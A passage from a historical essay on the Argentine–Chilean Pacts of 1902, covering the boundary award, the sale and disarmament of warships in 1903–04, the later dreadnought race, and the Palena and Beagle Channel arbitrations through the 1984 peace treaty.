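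Further south, Captain Crosthwait placed pillar 62 on the shore of Lake San Martín on 28 February. Wikiwand's *Herbert Leland Crosthwait* describes it as a pile of stones with a note in a bottle, left because he was short of time. Between this pillar and Mount Fitz Roy, the tribunal had told the surveyors to follow "the local water-parting", but it didn't know where that ran, and nobody explored the land. That stretch of the border stayed in dispute until the 1990s.

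### Why both sides accepted it

Edward VII invited the two countries' ministers to receive the award on 25 November. On 22 November, the Valparaíso newspaper *La Unión* reported details of the award from an Argentine source and warned its readers to treat them with caution. The leak did not increase Chilean confidence in the result.

In Buenos Aires, *La Nación* said that the tribunal had rejected Chile's water-parting line and that Argentina had won, although it admitted that the tribunal had not adopted all of Moreno's line. This account comes from a report in the Chilean paper *La Unión*, so it may not represent Argentine opinion as a whole. In Chile, *La Unión* and *El Mercurio* were both unhappy with the award and, according to Cofré Osorio and Farías Cárdenas, accused the tribunal of rewarding Argentina for settling valleys it had promised to leave alone. *El Mercurio* thought the tribunal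 had given Chile the larger area to make up for this.

Two papers complained about the award, but neither government refused it. The decision was binding, and the tribunal had made it easier to accept by never saying that either government was wrong. Each could claim a gain, Argentina in the valleys and Chile in total area. Most settlers could stay where they were, under the flag they expected. Applying Chile's rule strictly would have put the Welsh colony in Chile, and applying Argentina's would have given Argentina much of the Aisén and the Cisnes. Either decision would have been easier to defend as law but harder for the loser to carry out.

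The compromise also caused problems that a rule would have avoided. If the border had been the continental water-parting everywhere, a surveyor who found a mistake on the map could have corrected it by following the water. When the tribunal's description of the Encuentro turned out to be impossible, the award contained no general principle to replace it, and later judges had to work out what the tribunal had meant. A rule would still have required surveys. Chile later argued that nobody identified the true continental water-parting near Mount Fitz Roy until the late 1940s. Cruchaga Ossa's *Nuestro límite internacional en la Patagonia* praises both countries for respecting the award but notes that some sectors remained badly marked and that the two countries' official maps still differed greatly.

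The award also set a bad example, because it appeared to reward settling disputed land. The two governments had promised in December 1900 not to change the situation on the ground while they waited for the award, but the tribunal then drew a border that left many Argentine settlements in Argentina. *El Mercurio* thought Chile might have lost Última Esperanza if Chileans had not occupied it so early. The Chilean government soon began a colonisation programme there to secure what it had won.

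## Selling and disarming the ships, 1903 and 1904

By the time Holdich's officers began putting up boundary pillars in early 1903, Argentina and Chile had also agreed on what a just balance between their fleets would be. The naval convention gave them until September 1903 to reach that balance, and if they failed, Britain would have to decide.

### From a phrase to a list of ships

On 2 June 1902, five days after Argentina and Chile signed the Pacts, Gerard Lowther sent London a table comparing their fleets. According to Couyoumdjian, Chile was behind in the number, type and quality of its ships, although its better-trained crews made up part of the difference. If Britain had to arbitrate, it would therefore start from evidence that Argentina had more to give up.

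President Riesco asked Chile's admirals how to proceed. One possibility was for the two navies to share out the four unfinished ships and sell or disarm older ones. Jorge Montt, the admiral and former president, signed the reply on 20 October. The admirals thought cancelling all four building contracts would be cheapest. They also thought Chile should sell its battleship *Capitán Prat* and Argentina should completely disarm the *Pueyrredón* and the *Belgrano*, or any other two armoured cruisers of that class.

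Argentina accepted the substance of this plan. On 9 January 1903 its foreign minister, Luis María Drago, and the Chilean minister in Buenos Aires, Carlos Concha, signed an agreement, which Wehberg prints in full. Both countries would sell their unfinished ships as soon as possible. Chile would disarm the *Prat* instead of selling it. Argentina would disarm the *Pueyrredón* and the *Garibaldi*, which was the oldest of its four armoured cruisers, and keep the newer *Belgrano*.

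Drago and Concha named three ships to disarm instead of setting a tonnage or a ratio, so they did not have to argue over how much an old ironclad was worth compared with a new cruiser. The forces left in service were still roughly equal. Argentina kept two armoured cruisers, the *San Martín* and the *Belgrano*, with a combined displacement of about 13,800 tons. Chile kept the *Esmeralda* and the *O'Higgins*, at about 15,500. Before the agreement, Argentina's four armoured cruisers had displaced 27,600 tons, against 22,400 for Chile's two and the *Prat*.

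Chile did well out of the exchange. The *Prat* dated from the 1887 programme, and Britain's navy minister, Lord Selborne, thought it too old to interest any European navy. The two Argentine ships had been in service for less than seven years. In August the Chilean opponents of the Pacts had asked how two ships could equal four, and Argentina had now agreed to put two of its four out of use. But the opponents had also warned that a navy could quickly bring a disarmed ship back into service, and whether they were right depended on what disarming meant.

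### In the king's custody

The January 1903 agreement was stricter about the unfinished ships than the naval convention was. The two countries could keep building them while looking for buyers, but could never add them to their fleets, even after eighteen months' notice. Without this rule, Chile could have given notice in January 1903 and taken delivery of two new battleships in mid-1904, about when the yards finished them.

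To make the rule hard to break, both governments put the ships under the orders of Edward VII. They told him the ships could leave the yards only at their joint request, either because they had found a buyer or made a new agreement. They also promised to tell the builders not to deliver a ship to anyone without the king's express order. If Argentina alone had asked the Ansaldo yard in Genoa for the *Moreno*, Ansaldo would have needed an order from the king, who was not supposed to give one unless Chile had also asked.

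The ships stayed with their builders, so custody cost Britain almost nothing. But it depended on the builders' willingness to follow instructions, especially in Genoa, where the British king had no authority. Still, to release a ship, a yard would have had to defy Britain and disobey its own customer's written instructions.

The negotiators did not say whether the king could refuse an order that both countries asked for, and this omission soon mattered.

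### What counted as a disarmed ship

A disarmed ship had to be moored in a basin or port, with only enough crew aboard to look after equipment that could not be removed. The navy had to unload all the ship's coal, powder and ammunition, small-calibre guns, torpedoes and torpedo tubes, electric searchlights, boats and all other stores. It could build a roof over the decks to protect them.

The armour, engines and heavy guns stayed aboard. Argentina had no crane that could lift the gun turrets out of its armoured cruisers. Betbeder (1904) told the Argentine Congress in *Memoria del Ministerio de Marina correspondiente al ejercicio de 1903-1904* that the navy was still building the quay at Puerto Militar, its new base near Bahía Blanca. The navy planned to install cranes of up to 30 tons there.

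Drago and Concha did not define "small calibre". Oyarzábal (2017), in *Acorazados clase Giuseppe Garibaldi*, lists the *Garibaldi*'s armament as two 250 mm guns, ten 150 mm, six 120 mm, ten 57 mm, ten 37 mm and two machine guns. If only the 57 mm, 37 mm and machine guns counted as small, the disarmed ship would have kept its eighteen larger guns, including all those it needed to fight another cruiser.

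A navy could therefore have made such a ship usable again fairly quickly, by loading coal and ammunition and bringing back a crew. The main delay was legal, because a government had to give eighteen months' notice before rearming any of the three ships, unless the two countries agreed otherwise.

The agreement also had no provision for inspections, so each side had to rely on what it could see and read, which was quite a lot. A ship lying in port without coal, boats or a full crew was hard to mistake for one ready to sail, and reloading it would have taken many men and barges. Chile's navy ministry ordered the complete disarmament of the *Prat* on 28 February 1903 and published the decree in the official gazette three weeks later. Betbeder's report to Congress listed the Argentine ships and where they were moored.

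Foreign warships also used the Argentine base at Puerto Militar. Betbeder's list of ships in its dry dock includes the British cruiser *Cambrian*, for four days in April 1903, and the American cruiser *Newark*, for five days that November. Their officers might have noticed if Argentina had been preparing a large cruiser for war there, though they were not inspectors. None of this would have shown Chile whether ammunition was in a store ashore or still in a ship's magazine. If either country suspected a breach, it could take the matter to Britain as arbitrator.

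### A year of looking for a buyer

Antony Gibbs and Sons, a London merchant house with a branch in Valparaíso, saw a chance to earn a commission even before the agreement was signed. On 23 December 1902 it wrote to the branch that it might help the two countries carry it out. The firm doubted that they could sell all the ships at the same time, and suggested that a neutral party, perhaps Gibbs itself, sell them one after another and divide the proceeds. At the end of January 1903 Riesco's government entrusted the firm with selling the two battleships, the *Constitución* and the *Libertad*. Couyoumdjian reconstructs what followed from the firm's papers.

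Each battleship cost £1,054,202. Chile had already paid £484,000 on each, and owed another £67,000 per ship every two months until December 1903, with a final £168,202 due in February 1904. Chile still had to pay these instalments even though it was giving up the ships, and those from February to October 1903 came to £670,000 for the pair. When Gibbs found no buyer by the first deadline, in mid-February, Chile gave it more time in return for an advance to cover the next payments.

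Gibbs first approached Russia, Japan and Germany, and all three declined. News of the approaches alarmed the British government. On 5 February Selborne, First Lord of the Admiralty and a cousin of Alban Gibbs, asked the firm to take no further steps until he wrote again. The next day he added that the Foreign Office agreed Chile must, if possible, keep the ships from anyone who might cause Britain trouble.

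Prince Louis of Battenberg, the director of naval intelligence, told Gibbs's naval adviser that the United States would be the ideal buyer. He had no objection to Germany, Italy or Austria, but he opposed a sale to Russia and threatened that the king would veto it. The January 1903 agreement did not clearly give the king a veto. Argentina and Chile had asked the king to keep each country from getting the other's ships, and Battenberg was proposing to use that role to keep the ships from Russia, a rival of Britain.

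But the Admiralty did not want the ships either. It objected that they did not follow its own designs, that nobody had supervised their construction for the Royal Navy, and that their main guns were too weak. On 2 March the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, told the Commons that the ships were "not suitable", according to Hansard (1903), the record of parliamentary debates. The Spectator (1903) warned that potential enemies would probably buy them.

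The search for buyers went on through the spring. The United States built its warships at home and would have needed money from Congress first. Japan said it could not afford the battleships, and Austria-Hungary refused them at once. By July, Spain's parliament had not considered the country's naval programme. Armstrong and Vickers were reluctant to help resell the ships they were building, because a cheap sale would have lowered the price they could ask for their next ship.

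The table shows the main bids for the two battleships together.

| Date in 1903 | Bidder | Price and terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Britain | £1,500,000, a third at once and the rest over two years | Chile refused |
| June to July | Flint & Co. of New York, supposedly for Japan | £1,800,000, with £325,000 more for the *Prat* | The expected offer never came |
| October to November | Japan | £1,600,000, half at once and the rest in instalments | Chile refused; Japan withdrew |
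| 25 November | Russia | £1,760,000 in cash | Gibbs outbid it |
| 1 December | Gibbs, for resale to Britain | £1,800,000 | Chile accepted |

Selborne made the April offer after visiting the *Constitución* in the yard. He would have bought the battleships in place of two armoured cruisers already in his budget. In June the Chilean naval council was ready to take £1.6 million, but Selborne said he could not find that much in two years. Chile took the sale away from Gibbs the same month, believing it had another buyer. By August Gibbs thought Britain was the only serious buyer at much above scrap value.

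The growing danger of war between Russia and Japan over Korea and Manchuria changed the market. Late in October Selborne told Alban Gibbs that Britain would not buy the ships but Japan was ready to. Japan appointed Gibbs its agent, but Chile's minister in London, Domingo Gana, was also negotiating with the Japanese at a higher price, and another middleman claimed to act for them. Because so many people were trying to sell it the ships, Japan concluded that Chile was desperate to sell, and on 20 November it suspended the purchase.

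Five days later Gibbs heard from Valparaíso that Russia had offered £1.76 million in cash. Gana told the Foreign Office that Chile had accepted, which was not true, and the news deeply concerned the Admiralty. Britain urged Japan to buy the ships. The Japanese thought the Russian bid was a bluff, barely improved their own, and ended the talks on 1 December.

Their suspicion was reasonable, since Gibbs had heard of the Russian bid only from the Chilean side or through Flint & Co. But Couyoumdjian thinks Russia probably did bid, perhaps because it had heard of Japan's interest, and Britain could not safely wait to find out. On 1 December Gibbs's Valparaíso branch told the firm to offer £1.8 million or give up. By then Gibbs had reached an understanding with the Admiralty, and it authorised the branch to buy at that price for resale to Britain at £1,875,000. Chile accepted, and both sides confirmed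 the deal the next day.

The Ashburton Guardian's *Scramble for Warships* (1904) gives a simpler version, in which Russia offered £1.8 million payable within 24 hours and Britain stepped in to protect its Japanese ally. Its main events match the Gibbs papers, but the £1.8 million it reports as Russia's bid is the price Gibbs had to pay, and it leaves out Britain's months of bargaining on its own behalf.

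The two contracts came to £2,108,404, so Chile lost £308,404, or nearly 15 per cent of the cost. A 1 per cent fee for the consulting engineer, Sir Edward Reed, would raise the loss to about £329,000, and interest would raise it further. The Admiralty told Parliament that the contract price was £2.2 million, which would make the loss £400,000. Gibbs's lower figure is more convincing because it matches the schedule of instalments to the pound. By waiting, Chile had at least got £300,000 more than Britain offered in April.

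### Ships that Britain had called unsuitable

The British cabinet approved the purchase without asking Parliament first. The contract was dated 2 December 1903, according to Hansard (1904), and on 23 December Britain paid each yard its £67,000 instalment. When ministers asked the Commons for the money early in 1904, members wanted to know why the Admiralty had bought ships it had rejected less than a year before (Hansard, *£1,270,000 (Supplementary), in respect of the following Navy Services*).

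Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, said Britain bought the ships because the price had fallen and because two battleships in another country's fleet might seriously disturb the balance of naval power. Britain's policy was to keep a navy equal to the combined navies of any two other powers. Ernest Pretyman, who spoke for the Admiralty, explained that if one of those powers had bought the ships, Britain would have had to build two more to match them. He said that buying them would "count four on a division", just as two members of Parliament switching sides changes the margin of a vote by four.

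Pretyman also said the pair had cost no more than two armoured cruisers and would let the navy drop one planned battleship, saving £1.25 million. On those figures, Britain got two battleships for £625,000 more than it would have spent on one.

One member, Hudson Kearley, complained that "unsuitable" had apparently meant "too expensive". He was partly right. Charles Ritchie, who had been Chancellor when Chile first offered the ships, said that he had objected to adding their cost to a naval budget that was already the largest ever, and that the Admiralty had not pressed him. Pretyman admitted that the earlier answer had been a little too strong. But the technical objection was also real, because the ships did not match the rest of the fleet and the navy had to order special ammunition that would not be ready until June 1904.

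Fear of Russia explains the timing of Britain's purchase better than the price does. In October Selborne had been content for Japan to have the ships at £1.6 million, but five weeks later Britain paid £275,000 more. Britain had custody of the ships, and Battenberg had talked of a veto, yet the government chose to buy them. It may have doubted that it could refuse to release them if Chile and Argentina both asked, or feared that by refusing it would lose the trust of two countries that had just accepted it as their permanent arbitrator.

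The purchase also made Britain the owner of ships it had held as custodian. Selborne had tried to slow Gibbs's search for other buyers in February and then made a low offer in April, so Britain's own interests had affected a sale it was supposed to supervise. Chile was free to refuse his offer, and competition in November raised the price. The arrangement was mainly meant to keep the ships out of both South American countries' fleets. Neither country needed a disinterested custodian for that, because Britain did not want the ships there either.

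Britain renamed the *Constitución* the *Swiftsure* and the *Libertad* the *Triumph*.

### The Argentine cruisers go to Japan

Argentina sold its ships much faster. Gibbs had asked about them early in the year with little success, and tried again on 26 November, when it thought it had lost the Chilean battleships to Russia. Gibbs heard that Argentina meant to auction the cruisers on 30 November, but they were still unsold on 3 December. Gibbs's Chilean partner Francisco Valdés Vergara then approached the Argentine government through José Antonio Terry, who had negotiated the Pacts. By 8 December Gibbs could offer the *Moreno* and the *Rivadavia* for £1.5 million plus commission.

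Japan had missed the chance to buy the battleships and now expected war. It agreed to buy the Argentine cruisers on 24 December and signed the final contract on the 30th. A press cable, *Sale of Argentine Cruisers*, reported a price of 7.5 million dollars, or about £1.54 million. This matches the total of £1.5 million for Argentina, £30,000 for Gibbs and £10,000 for its partners. Argentina had spent £1,520,000 on the ships, so it lost about £20,000, just over 1 per cent of what it had spent. The naval convention allowed the sale because Japan had no dispute with either Argentina or Chile.

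Japan renamed the *Rivadavia* the *Kasuga* and the *Moreno* the *Nisshin*. Warships Research (2017) reprints a report that they left Genoa at night, the *Kasuga* with a mainly Italian crew and the *Nisshin* with a mainly British one. War between Russia and Japan broke out in February 1904. A British firm had arranged the sale of the cruisers and Japan had paid the full price, but according to the newspaper article *The Naval Expert*, the German emperor wrote to the tsar that England had "presented" them to Japan and that it was a pity Russia had not bought them.

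All four ships thus stayed out of South America but remained in use. The sale moved them from a region where war had become less likely to one where it was about to begin, and strengthened the navies of two allied powers.

### The record to 1904

The deadline for reducing the fleets was 22 September 1903. If Chile's navy promptly carried out the February decree, it disarmed the *Prat* almost seven months early. The date on which Argentina disarmed the *Garibaldi* and the *Pueyrredón* is less certain. Betbeder told Congress in 1904 that Argentina had carried out its treaties with Chile and had kept its armoured ships disarmed under an economy programme begun after the Pacts. This suggests that Argentina also met the deadline.

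The two countries sold the four unfinished ships in December, more than two months after the deadline. This was probably not a breach, because the ships had never belonged to either fleet, so selling them did not reduce either fleet, and the January 1903 agreement required a sale only "in the shortest time possible". Both countries kept the more important promise never to take delivery of the ships.

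Argentina did more than it had promised. The *San Martín* lay at Puerto Militar with reduced armament beside the two ships on the list, and the *Belgrano* was laid up at Río Santiago, near La Plata. None of Argentina's four armoured cruisers was in full service. The navy used three protected cruisers for the year's training and replaced them with older, smaller ships from April 1904. It was still short of men, with 3,721 in service on 31 March 1904.

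The Argentine navy maintained the ships it laid up. The *San Martín* spent more than three months of 1903 in dry dock, and the *Pueyrredón* entered dry dock in March 1904 for a complete overhaul of its hull. This was allowed because both countries had agreed that disarmed ships needed care. Argentina also took delivery of 80 torpedoes from Europe. Chile could have asked whether these increased Argentina's naval armaments, and Argentina could have replied that they were weapons for coastal defence, which the naval convention exempted.

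By then, relations were good enough that such details caused little trouble. Montt, who had advised Riesco on which Argentine ships to disarm, led a Chilean delegation to Buenos Aires aboard two cruisers. Argentine warships escorted them in and out of the River Plate. During the visit Montt asked for a lighthouse at Cabo Vírgenes, by the Atlantic entrance to the Strait of Magellan, and the Argentine navy lit it on 15 April 1904.

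Later writers disagreed about how much the two countries had given up. Wehberg concluded in 1911 that both sides had observed the naval convention faithfully. He also quoted a French critic, Picard, who dismissed it as "beautiful promises" because the countries could rearm the three disarmed ships and might have had to make a new agreement if the unfinished ones had not sold. Picard was right that disarmament was reversible, but the unfinished ships were the newest and most powerful of the seven, and the two governments had barred them from both fleets whether or not anyone bought them.

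## What lasted and what did not, 1904 to today

The naval convention bound only Argentina and Chile. On 14 December 1904, a year after the two countries sold their unfinished ships, Brazil adopted a large naval programme. According to Bóveda's *Brasil inaugura la era del dreadnought*, it comprised three battleships of 14,000 tons, three armoured cruisers, six destroyers, twelve torpedo boats and three submarines.

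Brazil had no serious dispute with Argentina at the time. Its navy had fought the government in the revolts of the early 1890s and lost many of its ships, and the army had opposed rebuilding it. By 1904 coffee and rubber exports were bringing in money, and the foreign minister, the Baron of Rio Branco, wanted other countries to recognise Brazil as a power. Orso (2009), in *El clivaje cooperación*, adds that the Pacts alarmed Brazilian leaders, who feared that Argentina could now count on Chile as an ally in a war. Rio Branco had enough reasons to want a fleet without the Pacts, but they probably made the need seem more urgent.

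In 1906 Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four. That November Brazil dropped its 14,000-ton design for ships of more than 19,000 tons with twelve 12-inch guns each. Erhart (2019), in *The ‘Loose Dreadnoughts’*, dates the order to 1907 and counts three ships, with the third to follow once a building slip was free. Armstrong began work on the first in April 1907, when the naval convention still had at least a month to run.

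### How the naval convention ended

Historians give three different accounts of how the convention ended. According to Erhart, both countries kept to it, although by 1906 both were inclined to cancel it to respond to Brazil. Bóveda writes that Chile gave it up early in 1906 by telling Argentina that it planned to buy two large ships. Garay writes that the Argentine Congress denounced it, apparently in 1908.

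None of the three quotes a notice or an act of cancellation, but Congress had nothing left to denounce by the end of 1908, when Argentina authorised its new fleet. The convention's five years had ended in May or September 1907, depending on when they began. If Chile's announcement of early 1906 counted as formal notice, the eighteen-month period would have run out in the second half of 1907, about when the convention was ending anyway. Chile did not buy the two ships. An earthquake wrecked Valparaíso in August 1906, and the price of nitrate fell the next year.

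The convention therefore most likely expired in 1907. Both governments had been planning for its end for at least a year by then, but neither ordered a battleship while it was in force.

Ernesto Tornquist, the financier whose telegram had helped to start the talks of 1902, was partly responsible for that. In September 1906 he proposed to the British minister in Buenos Aires, William Haggard, that Brazil keep one of its three battleships and sell one each to Argentina and Chile. He also enlisted William Buchanan, the American who had divided the Puna de Atacama. Rio Branco, the Argentine president and the Argentine foreign minister all rejected the idea. But Tornquist went on lobbying against new warships, and in January 1907 the Argentine Congress ended its session without voting on them. Haggard thought that three months earlier it would have approved them almost unanimously.

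The United States also tried to stop the Brazilian programme, at the Pan-American conference of 1906. Rio Branco answered that giving in would reduce Brazil to the position of Cuba, where the Americans had a legal right to intervene. Brazil did not want to stop buying warships, whereas in 1902 both Argentina and Chile had wanted to stop before anyone offered to help them.

### Three fleets

The limit between Argentina and Chile could not last once Brazil made a large purchase of warships. If Argentina bought nothing, it would be far weaker than Brazil, but if it bought two dreadnoughts to roughly match Brazil, it would be far stronger than Chile, which had none. Argentina could not be level with both neighbours unless all three countries agreed on a limit.

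The dreadnought also made the old balance almost worthless. The January 1903 agreement had settled which armoured cruisers each side would keep in service, and these were no match for the new ships. *Percepción de amenazas y estrategias de equilibrio* (Ventura De Marco, 2023) cites a 1907 report from the Argentine naval archive, in which a commission of officers calculated that Brazil's three dreadnoughts would carry as many heavy guns as nine older battleships. The guns could pierce the armour of Argentina's cruisers from 12,000 metres. The commission wrote that in battle the Argentine fleet would be going to "a useless sacrifice".

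Years of tight budgets had made matters worse. The British minister reported in 1910 that shells fired in Argentine target practice "did little more than roll out of the muzzles".

Still, the convention was well timed. Without it, Argentina and Chile would probably have spent 1902 to 1906 buying battleships that the *Dreadnought* then made obsolete.

Argentina feared a blockade most. It exported about 80 per cent of its grain and beef, mostly through the River Plate, and the battleships that Brazil first ordered had a draught of 24 feet, exactly the limit for ships entering the river. Estanislao Zeballos, who had campaigned against the Pacts in 1902 and was foreign minister again from 1906, tried to get help from Chile, Argentina's old enemy. In October 1907, five years after the Pacts, the Chilean foreign minister and the Argentine minister in Santiago drafted a treaty among the three countries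 that included naval equivalence, according to 1914-1918-online's *ABC Pact (Alliance between Argentina, Brazil and Chile)* (2014). Rio Branco refused it. Bóveda describes a related plan for a defensive alliance between Argentina and Chile, which Chile would not sign for fear of making an enemy of Brazil.

Zeballos next proposed to give Brazil eight days to hand over one of its dreadnoughts. If it refused, the Argentine fleet and 50,000 reservists would seize Rio de Janeiro. By his own account, the cabinet approved the plan on 10 June 1908 without objection. It leaked to the newspapers, and he resigned six days later.

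Congress then funded a fleet instead, under a law of 17 December 1908 that provided for two dreadnoughts, six destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, with the option of a third dreadnought. Argentina named the two dreadnoughts after the cruisers it had sold to Japan.

| Country | Dreadnought | Ordered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | *Minas Geraes*, *São Paulo* | 1907 | Delivered in 1910 |
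| Brazil | *Rio de Janeiro* | 1907, later redesigned | Sold to the Ottoman Empire in 1913; Britain seized it in 1914 |
| Argentina | *Rivadavia*, *Moreno* | 1910 | Completed in December 1914 and February 1915 |
| Chile | *Almirante Latorre* | 1911 | Britain bought it in 1914 and sold it back in 1920 |
| Chile | *Almirante Cochrane* | 1911 | Britain bought it and made it an aircraft carrier |
| Brazil | *Riachuelo* | 1914 | Cancelled in 1915 |

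Brazil built mainly for prestige and to end its naval inferiority to Argentina and Chile, and it repeatedly denied that its ships were meant for use against Argentina. Argentina built against Brazil but also watched Chile. Ventura De Marco found that in 1912 Argentina's naval commission in Europe obtained secret details of the guns of Chile's *Cochrane*. Chile built chiefly because Argentina had, though it also worried about Peru's purchases. The rivalry that the convention had suspended therefore returned indirectly, set off by Brazil's building. Argentina and Chile now had a settled border, and neither was ordering ships in expectation of war with the other.

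Attempts to agree on a limit continued. In March 1911 President Roque Sáenz Peña of Argentina sent an envoy to Rio de Janeiro, and the two governments agreed informally that neither would acquire a third battleship. Rio Branco wanted to include Chile, but Sáenz Peña refused because he thought it would offend Peru. Brazil sold its third ship before taking delivery but ordered another, the *Riachuelo*, in May 1914. That June and July Chile, which could not find a loan for its second dreadnought, asked Brazil whether each country might keep just one. Garay writes that Brazil had not replied by October. By then the First World War had ended the race, because Europe's shipyards were no longer building for South America.

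### The treaty of 1915

In 1914 Argentina, Brazil and Chile mediated between the United States and Mexico after American forces occupied the port of Veracruz. Their success encouraged them to improve relations with one another, and on 25 May 1915 their foreign ministers signed the ABC treaty, named after the three countries' initials, in Buenos Aires.

It covered disputes that fell outside the arbitration treaties the three countries already had with one another. Ferraro's *Una tendencia histórica* describes the procedure. A commission in Montevideo, with one member from each country, would investigate the dispute and report within a year, or eighteen months at most. The countries could not commit hostile acts until it reported. Afterwards, they could reject the report and do as they liked.

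The treaty would therefore have delayed a war without settling its cause. It was much weaker than the arbitration treaty of 1902, in which Argentina and Chile had promised to obey the arbitrator's decision, and it did not limit navies at all. Orso sees it as a product of distrust, since Argentine leaders wanted above all to prevent an alliance between Brazil and Chile. That may be too harsh, but the three governments did not value the treaty enough to bring it into force. Only Brazil ratified it. The Argentine Senate approved it but the Chamber of Deputies did not, and President Hipólito Yrigoyen, who took office in 1916, objected that it placed three countries above the rest of the continent. Chile had wanted a stronger treaty that included disarmament and a naval balance. A last attempt to discuss naval limits, before the Pan-American conference of 1923, failed when Argentina declined Brazil's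 invitation.

### The river that Captain Dickson could not find

The arbitration treaty between Argentina and Chile outlasted all this. Neither country gave notice to end it, so it renewed automatically until 1972, and the two countries used it twice in that time.

The earlier case concerned the stretch of the border near the Palena, where the award of 1902 had wrongly assumed that the river Encuentro reached Cerro Virgen. A joint boundary commission proposed a line in 1955, but people in Chile objected that it would put Chilean settlers in Argentina. In 1964 Chile applied to Britain under the treaty, and the next year both governments agreed on the question for the arbitrator.

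Britain appointed a court of three. Lord McNair, a former president of the International Court of Justice, sat with a geographer and an army surveyor, and a field mission photographed and mapped the area. In November 1965, while the case was under way, Argentine gendarmes killed a Chilean police lieutenant, Hernán Merino, at Laguna del Desierto, on another disputed part of the border.

The court worked out how much of the 1902 award it could still carry out, rather than starting again from the treaty of 1881. It kept Dickson's pillar, which stood at the right river, and Cerro Virgen, which was a real mountain. It compared the length, drainage area and flow of the Encuentro's two branches and chose the eastern as the main one. From there to the mountain, the old description matched nothing on the ground, so the court drew its own line. The resulting boundary divided the disputed land. Queen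 Elizabeth II made the award in December 1966, and both countries accepted it.

### Three islands in the Beagle Channel

The later case nearly caused a war. The Beagle Channel runs west to east along the southern shore of Tierra del Fuego, and three small islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, lie near its eastern mouth. The treaty of 1881 gave Chile all the islands south of the channel as far as Cape Horn, and gave Argentina those in the Atlantic east of Tierra del Fuego.

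Nobody had said exactly where the channel ended. Chile held that it ran straight on to the ocean and that the three islands, lying south of it, were Chilean. Argentina held that it turned south and passed west of the islands, which would leave them on the Atlantic side. The question came up in 1904, and by 1960 the two governments had agreed several times to arbitrate it but had ratified none of the agreements. In 1958 an Argentine warship shelled a light that Chile had put on Snipe, an islet in the channel.

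In December 1967 Chile applied to Britain for arbitration on its own, as the treaty of 1902 allowed. Argentina resisted because it had a dispute with Britain over the Falkland Islands, which it calls the Malvinas, and did not want Britain to decide its southern border. On 22 July 1971 Argentina and Chile signed an agreement that kept Britain as arbitrator in form only. Five judges of the International Court of Justice, from Britain, France, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States, would decide the case under international law. Britain could approve or reject their decision but not change it.

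Argentina gave notice in March 1972 that it would not renew the arbitration treaty, just over six months before the ten-year term ended. A new treaty sent future disputes to the International Court of Justice. The Beagle case continued under the 1971 agreement.

### How the Pacts came into the case

The Pacts gave Britain its role in the case and also supported Argentina's argument about the islands. Argentina claimed that all its agreements with Chile followed a general principle that kept Chile out of the Atlantic and Argentina out of the Pacific. The chief evidence was the protocol of 1893, but Argentines who defended the principle could also cite the Explanatory Act of July 1902, which linked each country's fleet to its own ocean.

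The Explanatory Act is weak evidence for this. In it, Terry and Vergara Donoso were explaining how large a fleet each country needed, and they did not assign any land. Besides, the disputed islands lie where the two oceans meet, so even a firm rule about oceans would not have settled who owned them.

The judges relied on the treaty of 1881, which they read as a complete settlement that gave every island in the region to one country or the other. They found that the protocol of 1893 had not changed this. In their view, the channel ran north of the islands. Old maps and Chile's long administration of them confirmed that reading, though the judges did not base their decision on either. All five agreed that Picton, Nueva and Lennox were Chilean. Britain approved the decision and announced it on 2 May 1977. Both countries had nine months to carry it out.

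### Argentina says no

On 25 January 1978, a week before the deadline, Argentina declared the award null. It accused the judges of misrepresenting its arguments, ruling on islands outside the case, contradicting themselves and making errors of history and geography. Most of these complaints were about the judges' reasoning, which would not have been grounds for review even under the treaty of 1902. The judges replied in March that the award remained binding, but they could not enforce it.

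The military rulers of Argentina and Chile, Jorge Rafael Videla and Augusto Pinochet, met twice early in 1978 and set up talks that ran until November without result. Chile then proposed taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but Argentina refused.

On 12 December the two foreign ministers met in Buenos Aires and agreed to ask the pope to mediate. Videla supported the idea, but Argentina's military commanders overruled him, and his foreign minister could not sign. Argentina had prepared to land troops on the disputed islands around 22 December and then attack across the Andes. Both fleets put to sea near Cape Horn. Chile mined mountain passes and, as in the 1890s, also had to consider Peru and Bolivia, and Bolivia had broken off relations with it that March.

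Storms held up the Argentine landings. On 22 December Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy, and Argentina called off the operation within hours of the time set for it.

### The pope's terms

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, travelled between the two capitals, and on 8 January 1979 the foreign ministers signed two documents in Montevideo. In them, the two countries asked the pope to mediate, promised not to use force and agreed to return their troops to the positions they had held in early 1977.

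As mediator, the pope could also address the open sea beyond the islands and the channel, which the 1971 agreement had not asked the court to decide. Countries were by then claiming zones 200 miles wide, and Argentina feared that the islands would make Chile an Atlantic power. In December 1980 the pope proposed that Chile should have the islands but only a narrow strip of water around them, and that the two countries should share a much larger area of sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina never gave a clear answer.

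Argentina invaded the Falklands in April 1982 and lost the war with Britain that followed. The military government fell, and Raúl Alfonsín, an elected president, took office in December 1983. He put the settlement with Chile to a non-binding vote in November 1984, and about four in five voters supported it. Argentina and Chile signed the Treaty of Peace and Friendship at the Vatican on 29 November. Chile kept the Beagle Channel islands, and most of the disputed sea to the east went to Argentina. Later disputes would go to a conciliation commission and then, if necessary, to arbitration. Despite the public support, the treaty passed the Argentine Senate by only one vote.

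### Why 1902 held and 1977 did not

The 1902 tribunal decided that the treaty did not fit the land, so it drew a compromise that let each government report a gain. The 1977 judges thought the treaty settled the question before them. Since both countries had told them to apply the law, they had no good ground for giving Argentina an island as consolation.

The stakes had also changed. The 1902 tribunal had divided farmland, whereas the islands had few inhabitants and little value as land. They mattered because of the sea around them, control of the passages near Cape Horn and, to many officers in both navies, the two countries' overlapping claims in Antarctica. The court could not rule on the sea, so Argentina had to imagine the worst about what it would lose there.

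Roca and Riesco signed the Pacts only six months before the 1902 award. Their congresses had approved the Pacts, and both men wanted the savings that peace would bring. The Argentine government that agreed to arbitration in 1971 was no longer in power by 1977. The commanders who seized power in 1976 had not chosen this court, and they divided power among the three armed services, so a president who wanted a settlement could not deliver one. Chile was also a dictatorship and accepted the award, but it had won, so its acceptance shows little about how dictatorships respond to defeat.

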